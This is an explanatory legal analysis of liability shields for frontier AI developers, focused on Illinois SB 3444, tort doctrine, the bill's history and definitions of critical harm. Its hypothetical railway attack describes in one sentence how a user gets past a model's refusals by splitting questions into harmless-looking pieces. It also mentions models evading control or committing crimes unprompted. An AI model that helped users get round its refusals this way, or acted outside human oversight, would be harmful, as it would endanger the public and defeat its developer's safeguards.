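# Liability Shields for Frontier AI Developers That Publish Safety Protocols: How to Judge Them

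## What a conditional liability shield changes

A liability shield, or safe harbour, is a legal rule that protects a defendant from civil claims if it meets stated conditions. Some recent bills in American states would give this protection to frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models, in return for publishing documents about safety. (People also use "safe harbour" for the protection of outside researchers who probe AI systems for flaws, which is a separate subject.)

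A safety protocol is a developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks. A transparency report, published with a particular model, summarises the developer's risk assessments and the steps it took in response.

The clearest example of such a bill is Illinois SB 3444 of 2026. It would shield a developer with a public safety plan from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Experts told Munis in April 2026 that it was unlikely to pass.

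How much a shield takes from victims depends on what they could have won without it. Their claim would rest on tort law, the mostly judge-made rules under which injured people sue for compensation. Each state has its own version. A hypothetical case will show how the rules apply.

Suppose that before releasing a general-purpose model to the public, a company publishes a safety protocol and a transparency report and runs the tests the protocol describes, including tests of whether the model will help a novice make a chemical weapon. Eight months after the release, a man the company has never heard of gets past the model's refusals by breaking his questions into harmless-looking pieces, and he releases a toxic gas in a crowded railway station. The gas kills 150 people and the attacker, who leaves no money. The victims' families sue the company, saying that any competent tester would have tried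 splitting up the questions and that the company never did.

### The negligence claim

Negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The families must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal link between the breach and the deaths, and damages.

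Duty seems easy to establish at first. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, and a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The passengers had no contract with the developer, but this duty does not require one.

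Suing a developer is harder when a third party misused the model, because judges sometimes rule that a defendant had no duty to guard against someone else's misconduct. Such a ruling ends the case before a jury hears it. Ramakrishnan quotes examples from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. Courts have held that car dealers have no duty to find out whether their customers have valid driving licences, and claims that a gun shop screened its buyers badly also call for a judge to review the question of duty first. Courts also consider how exposure to such suits would affect the community and whether anyone could insure against it. Ramakrishnan thinks it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse of their models, but he leaves open how far their duty should extend.

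Two groups of lawsuits over shootings are now testing the point. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's first ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. Families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district filed 41 suits in a federal court in California, and on 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss them all (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026). The plaintiffs invoked a California duty to protect third parties. OpenAI replied that the duty falls on licensed psychotherapists, and that neither it nor ChatGPT is one. It also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots.

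OpenAI faces lawsuits in Florida over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the plaintiffs amended their complaints, OpenAI asked the court in late November to dismiss the new versions too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

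The Tumbler Ridge suits are an imperfect guide to the railway case. The plaintiffs are suing mainly over OpenAI's silence about a user its own systems had flagged, whereas the railway families object to the release of a badly tested model. A judge could reject a duty to warn the police and still recognise a duty to test. The Florida claims are closer to the railway case, since one widow there says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

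If the judge accepts a duty, the jury decides whether the developer breached it. The families will want to know what the company tested, what its staff warned about, and why it released the model when it did. Most of that information is in the company's files, which the families can obtain through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. In one of the first suits of this kind, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, claims that OpenAI rushed the product to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. Litigation can also make such material public. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December the judge in the Tumbler Ridge suits ordered the plaintiffs to file nearly unredacted complaints publicly, against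 OpenAI's wishes. The order concerned access to court documents, not liability.

Ramakrishnan would make breach easier to prove when a model has plainly malfunctioned, for example by urging a user to commit suicide. The jury could then infer negligence from the behaviour alone, without expert testimony. It is hard to say whether the railway case would qualify, because the model gave help that its developer meant it to refuse, but only after a determined man had disguised what he wanted.

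To prove causation, the families must first show that the attack would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. If the man could have learned the same things from a textbook, or if better testing would not have stopped him, the claim fails. The families must also overcome the rule on intervening causes, under which a later wrongdoer's actions can relieve the defendant of liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts now tend to let third-party misuse have this effect only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. The company's own protocol helps the families here, because a developer that tests whether its model helps with chemical weapons can hardly claim that a chemical attack was unforeseeable. But foreseeability is a flexible standard, and some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for misuse they could foresee. States may well split over AI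 models as they have over guns.

In California, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule comes from AB 316, which the governor approved in October 2025 and which is now in California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports no known case of a defendant winning with that argument. It gives the example of Air Canada, which lost after telling a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

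AB 316 has a limited effect. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim, and the final text expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. Business groups had worried that the bill would bar any evidence about an AI system's part in events. The railway developer could therefore still blame the attacker. If the attacker had reached the model through a deployer, meaning a business or person that puts a developer's model to use, the developer could blame the deployer too. The act matters more when no human criminal is involved, as when a user tells a model to make money and it starts breaking into bank accounts unprompted.

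Judges sometimes limit damages for very large harms because they consider enormous or indeterminate liability unfair, and no court can collect more than the company has (a defendant that cannot pay the full sum is judgment-proof). Punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim, are also hard to get. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies their limited availability and the need to prove negligence as the two main shortcomings of current law for AI.

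### Product liability and strict liability

The families would probably add a claim in product liability, the law on defective products. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe this law as a mixture of strict rules, which make the defendant pay for the harm even if it was not at fault, and rules close to negligence, in proportions that vary by state. Lawyers often loosely call all of it strict.

All of this depends on whether the model counts as a product. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. The decision lawyers cite most is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal trial court in Florida, in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 the judge let her product claims go forward. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the court agreed that the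 chatbot was a product because the complaint traced the harm to defects in its design. A defence-side article, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, reads the decision more narrowly, as leaving the product question open. The parties settled before any ruling on the merits, so no appeal in the case can resolve which reading is right.

The next answers may come from California. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026 as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. In both groups of shooting suits, OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. In its Tumbler Ridge motion, it calls ChatGPT a dynamic online service rather than a static, tangible product.

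Developers can also invoke the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal statute that protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. Social media companies have recently had trouble with both defences. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that in June 2026 a Californian judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube on the ground that design features had harmed the plaintiff, whatever content she saw. Meta expects to win on appeal. The distinction between design and content would be awkward for the railway families, because the information the model gave out hurt them. They would have to base their case on missing safeguards.

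Even if courts ruled that AI models are products, product liability would leave gaps. It mostly applies to commercial sale or distribution, so Ramakrishnan doubts that it would cover stolen models, models that a company uses only internally, or many of the models that developers release openly for anyone to copy.

The remaining theory is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the rule for people who store explosives in towns or keep wild animals. If it applied, the families could skip the argument about testing. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues thought that frontier development could conceivably qualify, since few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. But courts rarely add activities to the list, and they have generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell a dangerous thing rather than use it. The Restatement (Third) also excludes any activity in common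 usage, and that exclusion will become harder to avoid as more companies build models with dangerous capabilities.

A legislature could impose strict liability by statute, and Weil favours something like this. Ramakrishnan objects that a general-purpose model does a lot of good that its developer isn't paid for. If the developer must still pay for all the harm, it will make the model refuse useful requests as well as dangerous ones. In his example, a model teaches programming well, and one pupil uses the skill to rob a crypto wallet. Almost nobody thinks the developer should pay for that theft.

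The railway families would plead three theories and probably rely on negligence. The judge might dismiss the negligence claim for lack of a duty, and a jury might reject it on breach or causation. Still, the families have a serious case, and the threat of it gives the developer a reason to settle, or to test more carefully beforehand.

### What compliance is ordinarily worth

The developer in the example published its documents and followed them. Under ordinary tort law, this would help it at trial but would not decide the case.

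The classic authority on custom is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals court decision. Two tugs lost their barges in a gale. The crews could have heard storm warnings by radio, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few owners in the trade supplied one. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. If custom were a full defence, companies could lower the legal standard by all neglecting the same precaution.

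Under the Restatement, complying with a statute or regulation is evidence of care, but a jury may still find negligence where a reasonable person would have done more. Courts give much more weight to violations of safety rules, often treating them as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts typically treat compliance as "necessary, but not sufficient" to avoid liability. A regulator writes one rule in advance for all companies and usually knows less about the technology than they do, whereas a jury considers a single company and what it knew at the time.

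A safety protocol deserves less deference than a regulation or an industry custom because the defendant wrote it. Even where state law requires a developer to publish a protocol, the developer normally chooses much of its content. In the railway case, both sides would want the jury to read the protocol. The company would use it to show that it took chemical weapons seriously, and the families would use it to show which test was missing.

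Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures are entitled to change this by making compliance a protection against tort claims, though they urge caution. A conditional shield protects developers that comply with a document they wrote themselves.

### Four forms of protection, applied to the railway case

A damages cap interferes least with the trial. The families go through discovery, argue about testing, and may win a public finding that the developer was careless. The cap then limits what they collect. Suppose the jury awards $6 million for each death, or $900 million in all, and the statute caps the developer's total liability at $90 million. Each family receives $600,000 and bears the other nine-tenths of its loss.

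A rebuttable presumption is a starting assumption in court that the other side can overturn with evidence. California's SB 813 of 2025 proposed one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes it as a presumption against liability for harms from an AI model certified by a private body that the state's Attorney General had designated. A presumption's effect depends on its terms. The railway families already have to prove that the developer was careless, so a presumption of reasonable care that they can overturn with ordinary evidence changes little for them. The presumption would matter more if the statute required "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". It would also matter more if it stopped the jury from inferring negligence from a malfunction, or if it extended to strict product claims, where the developer's care is otherwise irrelevant.

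The defendant must raise and prove an affirmative defence. The railway developer would have to show that it had met the statutory conditions, for instance that it published both documents before the release. If it succeeded, it would win even though the jury might have found its testing careless. The burden of proof gives the families some leverage, because they can demand documents that bear on the conditions. But if publication is the only condition, they can demand little beyond the two web pages and the dates on which the company posted them.

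Immunity bars the claim completely. A developer with immunity would normally ask the judge to dismiss the suit before discovery, so the families would get neither compensation nor access to the developer's internal records. The California Senate Judiciary Committee said the law disfavours immunity provisions because they weaken the incentive to take care and force injured people to absorb losses for which they are not responsible.

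Statutes that bar lawsuits often make an exception for recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk, so victims must prove more than negligence. If nobody at the railway developer had thought of splitting up the questions, the company was at most negligent, and the shield protects it. Now suppose an engineer had described the trick in a memo a month before the release, and a manager had read the memo and gone ahead. That could well be reckless, and the exception would let the families' lawsuit proceed. But the memo is in the company's files. If the judge rules on the shield before discovery, the families will have to allege recklessness without having seen the memo.

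## Reading a shield clause by clause: Illinois SB 3444

SB 3444 has a recklessness exception, so the railway families' trouble with the memo would arise under it too. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), is six pages long, and one sentence in section 10(a) grants the protection. A developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and it met two other conditions. It must have published a safety protocol on its website and adhered to that protocol "prior to the release of the frontier model", and it must have published a transparency report there when it released the model.

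The official synopsis at the top of the bill mentions publishing a safety protocol but not adhering to it. News coverage such as Quartz (2026) and CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* also leaves out adherence. The bill is therefore a little stricter than these summaries suggest.

The protection is open to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million of computing. PPC Land (2026), citing Wired, lists OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta as likely to qualify. The railway attack would count as a critical harm because a chemical weapon killed more than 100 people.

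### What the families would lose

Because the railway company published both documents and followed its protocol, section 10(a) would defeat the families' negligence claim, even if a jury thought the testing was careless. The section covers every kind of liability, so it would also defeat their strict liability claims, whether based on a defective product or a dangerous activity. It does not distinguish between private and public plaintiffs, so the company could also invoke it if Illinois sued to recover what it had spent on hospitals and police.

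The families could still sue the company for causing the deaths intentionally or recklessly. They could also sue other defendants, because the bill protects only developers. If the attacker had reached the model through a small firm's chemistry app, that firm would face a negligence claim without the developer as a co-defendant, and the bill leaves open whether the firm could make the developer pay part of the damages. Victims of harms below the threshold keep all their claims. Victims in other states might persuade a court to apply their own state's tort law, since the bill has no rule about where the harm must happen.

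The recklessness exception is worded more narrowly than the definition of critical harm. The definition covers harm that a frontier model "caused or materially enabled", but the exception applies only if the developer intentionally or recklessly "cause[d]" the harm. The railway company could argue that the attacker caused the deaths and the model at most enabled them, so even the manager who read the memo and went ahead did not recklessly cause them. A court might well reject this argument, because it would make the exception almost useless in weapons cases. A drafter could prevent the dispute by adding "or materially enable" to the exception. The families might also have to show that the manager disregarded a risk of mass death, not just a risk of some injury.

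A larger problem is that the adherence condition in section 10(a) covers only what the developer did before release. Yet under section 15, a developer that deploys its own model must describe in the protocol how it will monitor for critical harm and how it would respond. Suppose the railway company promised to scan conversations every day for signs of weapons work but dropped the scans after a month to save money, and the attack came seven months later. The company would still meet the condition, and the families would have to prove that dropping the scans was reckless. A bill could instead require adherence up to the date of the harm.

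Both document conditions also assume that the developer has released the model. But a model could cause a catastrophe while its developer was still testing it or using it only internally. A court would then have to decide whether the developer loses the shield because it published no transparency report, or whether it never needed to publish one.

### Routes around the conditions

The shield's two document conditions do not apply if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between the new model and one that it evaluated earlier "in a manner substantially similar to this Act". (PPC Land describes this exemption as lifting only the protocol requirement, but the text lifts the transparency report too.) The exemption is sensible because companies update their models often, and a new report for every small fix would waste effort. The wording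 is also fairly strict. A company that advertises a new model as a great advance would struggle to claim that it foresaw no material difference. Nor can a company make ten small updates and compare each one only with the one before, because the comparison must be with a model it has evaluated.

However, the developer makes the comparison itself and does not have to write it down. The less it tests the new model, the fewer differences it is likely to foresee. The word "reasonably" would let a court ask what a careful developer would have foreseen, but that question resembles the negligence inquiry the shield is meant to remove. If the developer had to file a dated note before release, naming the earlier model and explaining why the new one is not materially different, a court would have a record to examine.

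Section 10(b) gives a developer two more ways to qualify for the shield if it has "produced" a protocol in a manner substantially similar to the Act. Because section 10(a) uses the word "published" instead, a developer could argue that an unpublished protocol is enough under section 10(b). Section 10(b) also does not mention a transparency report.

Under the European route, a developer qualifies if it "agrees to be bound" by the safety and security rules developed under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. PPC Land identifies these rules with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which was finalized on 10 July 2025. A developer that signed the code and then broke it would still meet the literal condition, and it is unclear whether the families could use the breach to defeat the shield. "Complies with" would be safer wording than "agrees to be bound by."

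The federal route requires the developer to sign an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement must give the agency access to the developer's frontier models for research and evaluation. It must also facilitate evaluations of risks such as cyber and biological ones, and allow the government to release information about its evaluations of publicly released models. But the agency need not have tested the model that caused the harm, and no model has to pass an evaluation. In the railway case, the agency might have tested an older model for biological risks and never evaluated chemical risks.

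Several companies have already signed agreements of roughly this kind. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* mentions an announcement that Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to let CAISI, the federal government's AI evaluator, test their models before deployment. Whether those agreements would satisfy section 10(b) depends on their terms. Transformer also reports that the announcement disappeared from CAISI's website, seemingly because intelligence agencies were competing to take over the evaluations. Such disputes could affect how much federal testing a shielded developer's models receive, and Illinois legislators would have no control over them.

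Under Section 25(b), a developer also counts as complying with the Illinois act if it complies with another state's "substantially similar" safety and security framework. The obvious candidates are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to have safety frameworks and follow them. A developer could therefore gain a liability shield in Illinois by obeying California's law. The families could argue that a law without a shield is not substantially similar to one whose main provision is a shield. If the judge rejected that argument, an Illinois court would have to decide whether the developer had complied with California law, possibly before any California authority had looked into it.

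A developer may make "appropriate redactions" to either document as necessary to protect the model's security and integrity, trade secrets and proprietary information. Some redaction is unavoidable, because a detailed account of how a developer tested its model for chemical weapons risks could help an attacker. But "proprietary information" could cover much of what a company knows about its own model, and the developer does not have to give an official the complete version or explain what it removed. A plaintiff would probably see the missing passages only in discovery. The bill also does not settle whether a court should measure adherence against the published version or the complete one.

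Finally, under section 25(a) the act stops applying if the federal government adopts "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers by law or regulation. This could hurt developers, because the shield would lapse with the rest of the act, and ordinary tort law would return unless the federal rules contained their own shield. The bill doesn't specify who decides whether two sets of requirements overlap, or which rules apply when a model released before the federal rules causes harm after them, so a company could publish everything on time and still not know whether it was protected.

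### Gaps in the drafting

Section 10(b) treats a developer that takes the European or federal route as having "complied with subsection (a)", which contains the recklessness exception as well as the document conditions. The more natural reading is that a federal agreement replaces only the two documents, because nobody would ordinarily say that a company "complied with" not having been reckless. But the section could also be read more broadly, so that a developer with a federal agreement has satisfied all of subsection (a) and is immune even if it was reckless. Billions of dollars could depend on which reading prevails, and a few words limiting section 10(b) to the document conditions would settle the question.

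A plaintiff could argue the opposite, that deemed compliance brings no immunity because section 10(a) protects only developers that actually published the documents and adhered to them. This argument is weaker because the documents are only conditions of the shield, so section 10(b) would have hardly any effect if deemed compliance did not bring immunity.

The bill does not assign the burden of proof. Courts commonly make a party that relies on a statutory exception prove that it qualifies, so the developer would probably have to prove publication and adherence. It is less clear who must prove or disprove recklessness. The bill's wording makes the absence of recklessness a condition for protection, which suggests that the developer must prove it. PPC Land instead assumes that plaintiffs must prove intent or recklessness before the developer can be liable. If the railway company had to prove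 that it was not reckless, it could hardly do so without letting the families examine its files, including the memo.

The phrase "shall not be held liable" also doesn't make clear whether the protection is an affirmative defence that the developer must prove at trial or an immunity that ends the suit at the start. The families would point out that the bill doesn't expressly forbid anyone to file a suit or seek discovery. The developer would reply that a trial is pointless if its website shows both documents and the complaint describes only carelessness.

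In practice, nobody would check whether a developer was doing what it promised until a critical harm had occurred and a court asked. No agency receives the protocol or the report, and no auditor has to examine them. The developer must explain whether and how it will use third parties to assess its models, but it may say that it won't use any. Only developers that take the federal route have to file anything. They must certify to the Illinois Attorney General that their agreement meets the three requirements. A materially false certification is "a violation of this Act", but the bill sets no penalty for violations. A developer that ignores the bill breaks no rule and goes without the shield.

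### The bill's history

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444 on 4 February 2026. According to the Illinois General Assembly's action record, *SB3444* (2026), the bill went to the Executive Committee on 17 February and to AI and Social Media the next day. The Senate then extended the committee deadline from 27 March to 24 April, and later to 15 May and 22 May.

The bill drew national attention on 9 April, when Wired reported that OpenAI supported it. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs team had testified in its favour. According to PPC Land's summary of the Wired report, she warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and said that state laws could be effective if they promoted harmony with federal systems. OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while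 still giving people and businesses access to the technology.

The harmonisation argument fits part of the bill but does not explain the liability shield, because states can align their publication rules without changing liability. It fits the European, federal and interstate routes, which would all let a company follow one rulebook instead of several, and the expiry clause, which gives way to federal rules. It is also consistent with OpenAI's wider lobbying. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) describes a plan by Chris Lehane, the company's top lobbyist, to shape national policy state by state while Congress is deadlocked. OpenAI also told CBS News that it wanted enforcement with penalties similar to those in California and New York, but the bill as introduced has no penalties.

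Anthropic announced its opposition within days. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That slightly overstates the bill's protection, given the recklessness exception and the threshold for critical harm. In a statement to CBS News, Anthropic was friendlier to Cunningham and offered to work with him on changes that would combine transparency with "real accountability". Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*, also drawing on Wired, reports that the company was lobbying behind the scenes to change or defeat the bill. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require independent audits.

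Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, also criticized the bill. She told Munis that a company's state of mind typically does not matter when it engages in highly dangerous activities, and that the bill set the bar "very low". She was comparing the bill with strict liability, which courts may never apply to AI developers. The more realistic loss to victims is that they would have to prove recklessness instead of negligence, which is still a considerable loss. Lior added that it would be very hard to prove that a developer did something intentionally with AI. Proof of recklessness would be enough under the bill, but plaintiffs would still need evidence of what people at the company knew.

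Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. His opposition is unsurprising, since he has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. But his description of the exchange is fair, because under section 10(b) a developer could qualify by writing a protocol and signing an agreement.

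In a LinkedIn post quoted by PPC Land, Elena Gurevich, an AI and intellectual property attorney, raised a less convincing objection. She worried that defining an AI model as a "component of a system", as the bill does, would leave no legal subject to hold responsible. But the responsible party in the bill is the developer, a person or organisation, however the model is defined. She also worried that the definition could include components that are not really AI, but this matters little in practice because a frontier model must also pass the threshold for computing or cost.

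Opponents also cited a poll. According to PPC Land, Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, told Wired that his group had asked Illinois residents whether AI companies "should be exempt from liability" and that 90 percent were against it. The group also campaigned on the issue and had supported the rival bill since its first version. His remark paraphrases the question and omits the sample size and date. As he described it, the question did not mention the published documents, the recklessness exception or the bill's restriction to very large harms, so respondents may have pictured a complete exemption for all AI companies. The result is decent evidence that a general exemption would be unpopular in Illinois, but it does not measure opinion on the conditional shield in SB 3444.

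Cunningham himself was backing away from the shield by mid-April. In an email to Politico, quoted by PPC Land, he wrote that it was "highly unlikely that the final product will include sweeping liability relief for AI developers". He may have regarded the clause as a starting point for negotiation. On 13 May he led a news conference to present eight AI bills, which Schweikert (2026), in *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*, describes as partly a product of nearly 11 hours of hearings the month before. SB 3444 was not among them, but SB 315, a successor to SB 3261, was. Cunningham said that by following California and New York the senators hoped to create a "de facto national standard". SB 315 thus offered another route to OpenAI's stated goal of harmonisation, without a liability shield.

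That same week, OpenAI's Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Transformer obtained the testimony, and *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quoted it on 15 May. Niedermeyer wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill for its contribution to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbour for an endorsement.

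Her earlier testimony, at least as Wired quoted it, concerns the patchwork of state laws, not liability. But her explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. SB 3444 makes publication only a condition of the shield, so without the shield it would not oblige developers to publish anything, and OpenAI would have little left to support. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer, which makes it less likely that the company had overlooked the main clause. OpenAI's spokesperson said that getting legislation right was an iterative process. The company endorsed SB 315, as Anthropic had, and the governor signed that bill on 6 July, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*.

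SB 3444 never came to a recorded vote in the spring session. On 22 May the Senate sent it back under Rule 3-9(a) to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go. BillTrack50 (2026), a tracking service, lists that referral as the last action on the bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) shows that another AI safety bill went back under the same rule on the same day, so the most likely explanation is that both had missed the deadline. The referral does not formally kill SB 3444, and legislators could in principle revive it until the 104th General Assembly ends in January 2027.

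## Defining critical harm

In a liability shield, the definition of critical harm determines which victims lose their negligence claims. Even if SB 3444 lapses in January 2027, its definition could easily return in another bill, because legislators have been copying such definitions from one another since 2024.

### The definitions compared

The earliest of these bills is California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which has a similar ban but defines critical harm more exactly. The text is in *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

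California then started again with SB 53, which defines "catastrophic risk" instead of critical harm (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York later repealed the first version of its RAISE Act and adopted California's definition in a new version (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Illinois used the same definition in SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard.

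Two federal proposals borrow heavily from California. The first is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (*Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, 2026). The second is Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, which the company has shown to members of Congress but has not published, so the table relies on press reports for it, chiefly CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

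| Text | Dead or seriously injured | Money | Causes covered | Causal test | One incident required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", undefined | $500 million, adjusted for inflation; no money test for CBRN weapons | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for; crimes by a model under limited human oversight; other harms of comparable severity | Model "caused or materially enabled" the harm; publicly available information excluded | No |
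| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | CBRN weapons; crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention | Developer's use, storage or release of the model "caused or materially enabled" the harm; extra conditions if a human inflicted it | No |
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | As in the first RAISE Act, with a wider range of crimes | A frontier model "caused or materially enabled" the harm | No |
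| California SB 53; RAISE Act as finally enacted; Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | Foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will "materially contribute"; publicly available information excluded | Yes |
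| Federal FRONTIER Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | As in SB 53, but the help must not be publicly available and may concern cyber weapons too | As in SB 53 | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, as reported | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; a model evading control | Foreseeable, imminent risk; exact wording unpublished | Not reported |

The AEGIS draft seems narrower than the framework Anthropic published in June 2026, which, according to Quartz, also covered using AI to speed up AI development. The reported list of causes would leave out a chemical attack like the one in the railway example.

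### Where SB 3444 got its wording

SB 3444's definition almost certainly comes from the first RAISE Act. Both texts have the same numbers (100 people and $1 billion), the same causal phrase and the same two causes, which can be called the weapons clause and the autonomy clause. Both also make the same grammatical slip, describing conduct that "acts" with no meaningful human intervention. SB 1047 contains the slip too, so New York probably copied it from California, but SB 1047 has neither number. Another sign of copying is that SB 3444's drafter changed New York's "crime" to "criminal offense" but left "such a crime" at the end of the same sentence. California had enacted its newer definition four months before Senator Cunningham filed SB 3444, so the drafter could have used that one.

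SB 3444 makes some substantive changes to the language of New York's bill. The autonomy clause in New York's bill covered crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and SB 3444 lowers "gross negligence" to "negligence". New York's bill counted damage to rights "in money or property", and SB 3444 omits money. SB 3444 also drops the requirement that the harm result from something the developer did with the model.

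The last change is that SB 3444 omits the conditions New York's first bill placed on harm by an intervening human. Under that bill, such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the human's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. The drafter had good reason to omit these conditions, because in a shield they would have let a developer escape liability by proving that it could have foreseen and prevented the attack. The omission extends the shield to unforeseeable attacks, but victims lose little because a negligence claim over such an attack would normally fail anyway.

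New York's bill also preserved every right and remedy under existing law, so the definition of critical harm could not bar anyone's legal claim. That became possible only when Illinois used the definition in a liability shield.

### Duties and protection

A broad definition of critical harm gives developers more duties under a safety statute, but under a liability shield it protects them in more cases and leaves more victims without a claim. For example, lowering SB 3444's threshold from 100 people to California's 50 would let developers escape liability for smaller disasters, even though the change might sound tougher on them.

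Exemptions likewise have opposite effects in a safety statute and a liability shield. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists several that legislators added to SB 53, for publicly available information, loss of share value and lawful federal activity. These relieve developers of duties under SB 53, but in a shield each one would leave some victims free to sue under ordinary tort law.

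The newer definitions also concern a risk, which a developer assesses before any harm has happened. A developer preparing its tests must consider whether a model could help someone kill dozens of people, and the difference between 50 and 51 will not change what it does. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan gives the FRONTIER Act's threshold as "50+" deaths or serious injuries, although the bill requires more than 50. That mistake is harmless for assessing risk, but under a shield, a court has to count real victims after the event, and a difference of one victim can decide the case.

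### The hundredth victim

Suppose the gas in the railway station kills 40 people and seriously injures 59. The total is 99, so ordinary law applies. If a jury finds the developer negligent and awards an average of $3 million per victim, the developer owes $297 million. One more serious injury would make the harm critical, and a developer that had met the publication conditions and was merely careless would owe the 100 victims nothing.

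The company could therefore save $297 million by finding a hundredth victim. Its lawyers would look for a survivor with permanent lung damage and call doctors to prove it, while the other victims' lawyers would try to show that she was recovering. In an ordinary injury case, each side would argue the opposite. The survivor would not have to be a plaintiff, because the definition counts injured people, not claims. If she did sue, she would have a reason to play down her condition, since proof of a serious injury would eliminate even the small claim she would have for a minor one.

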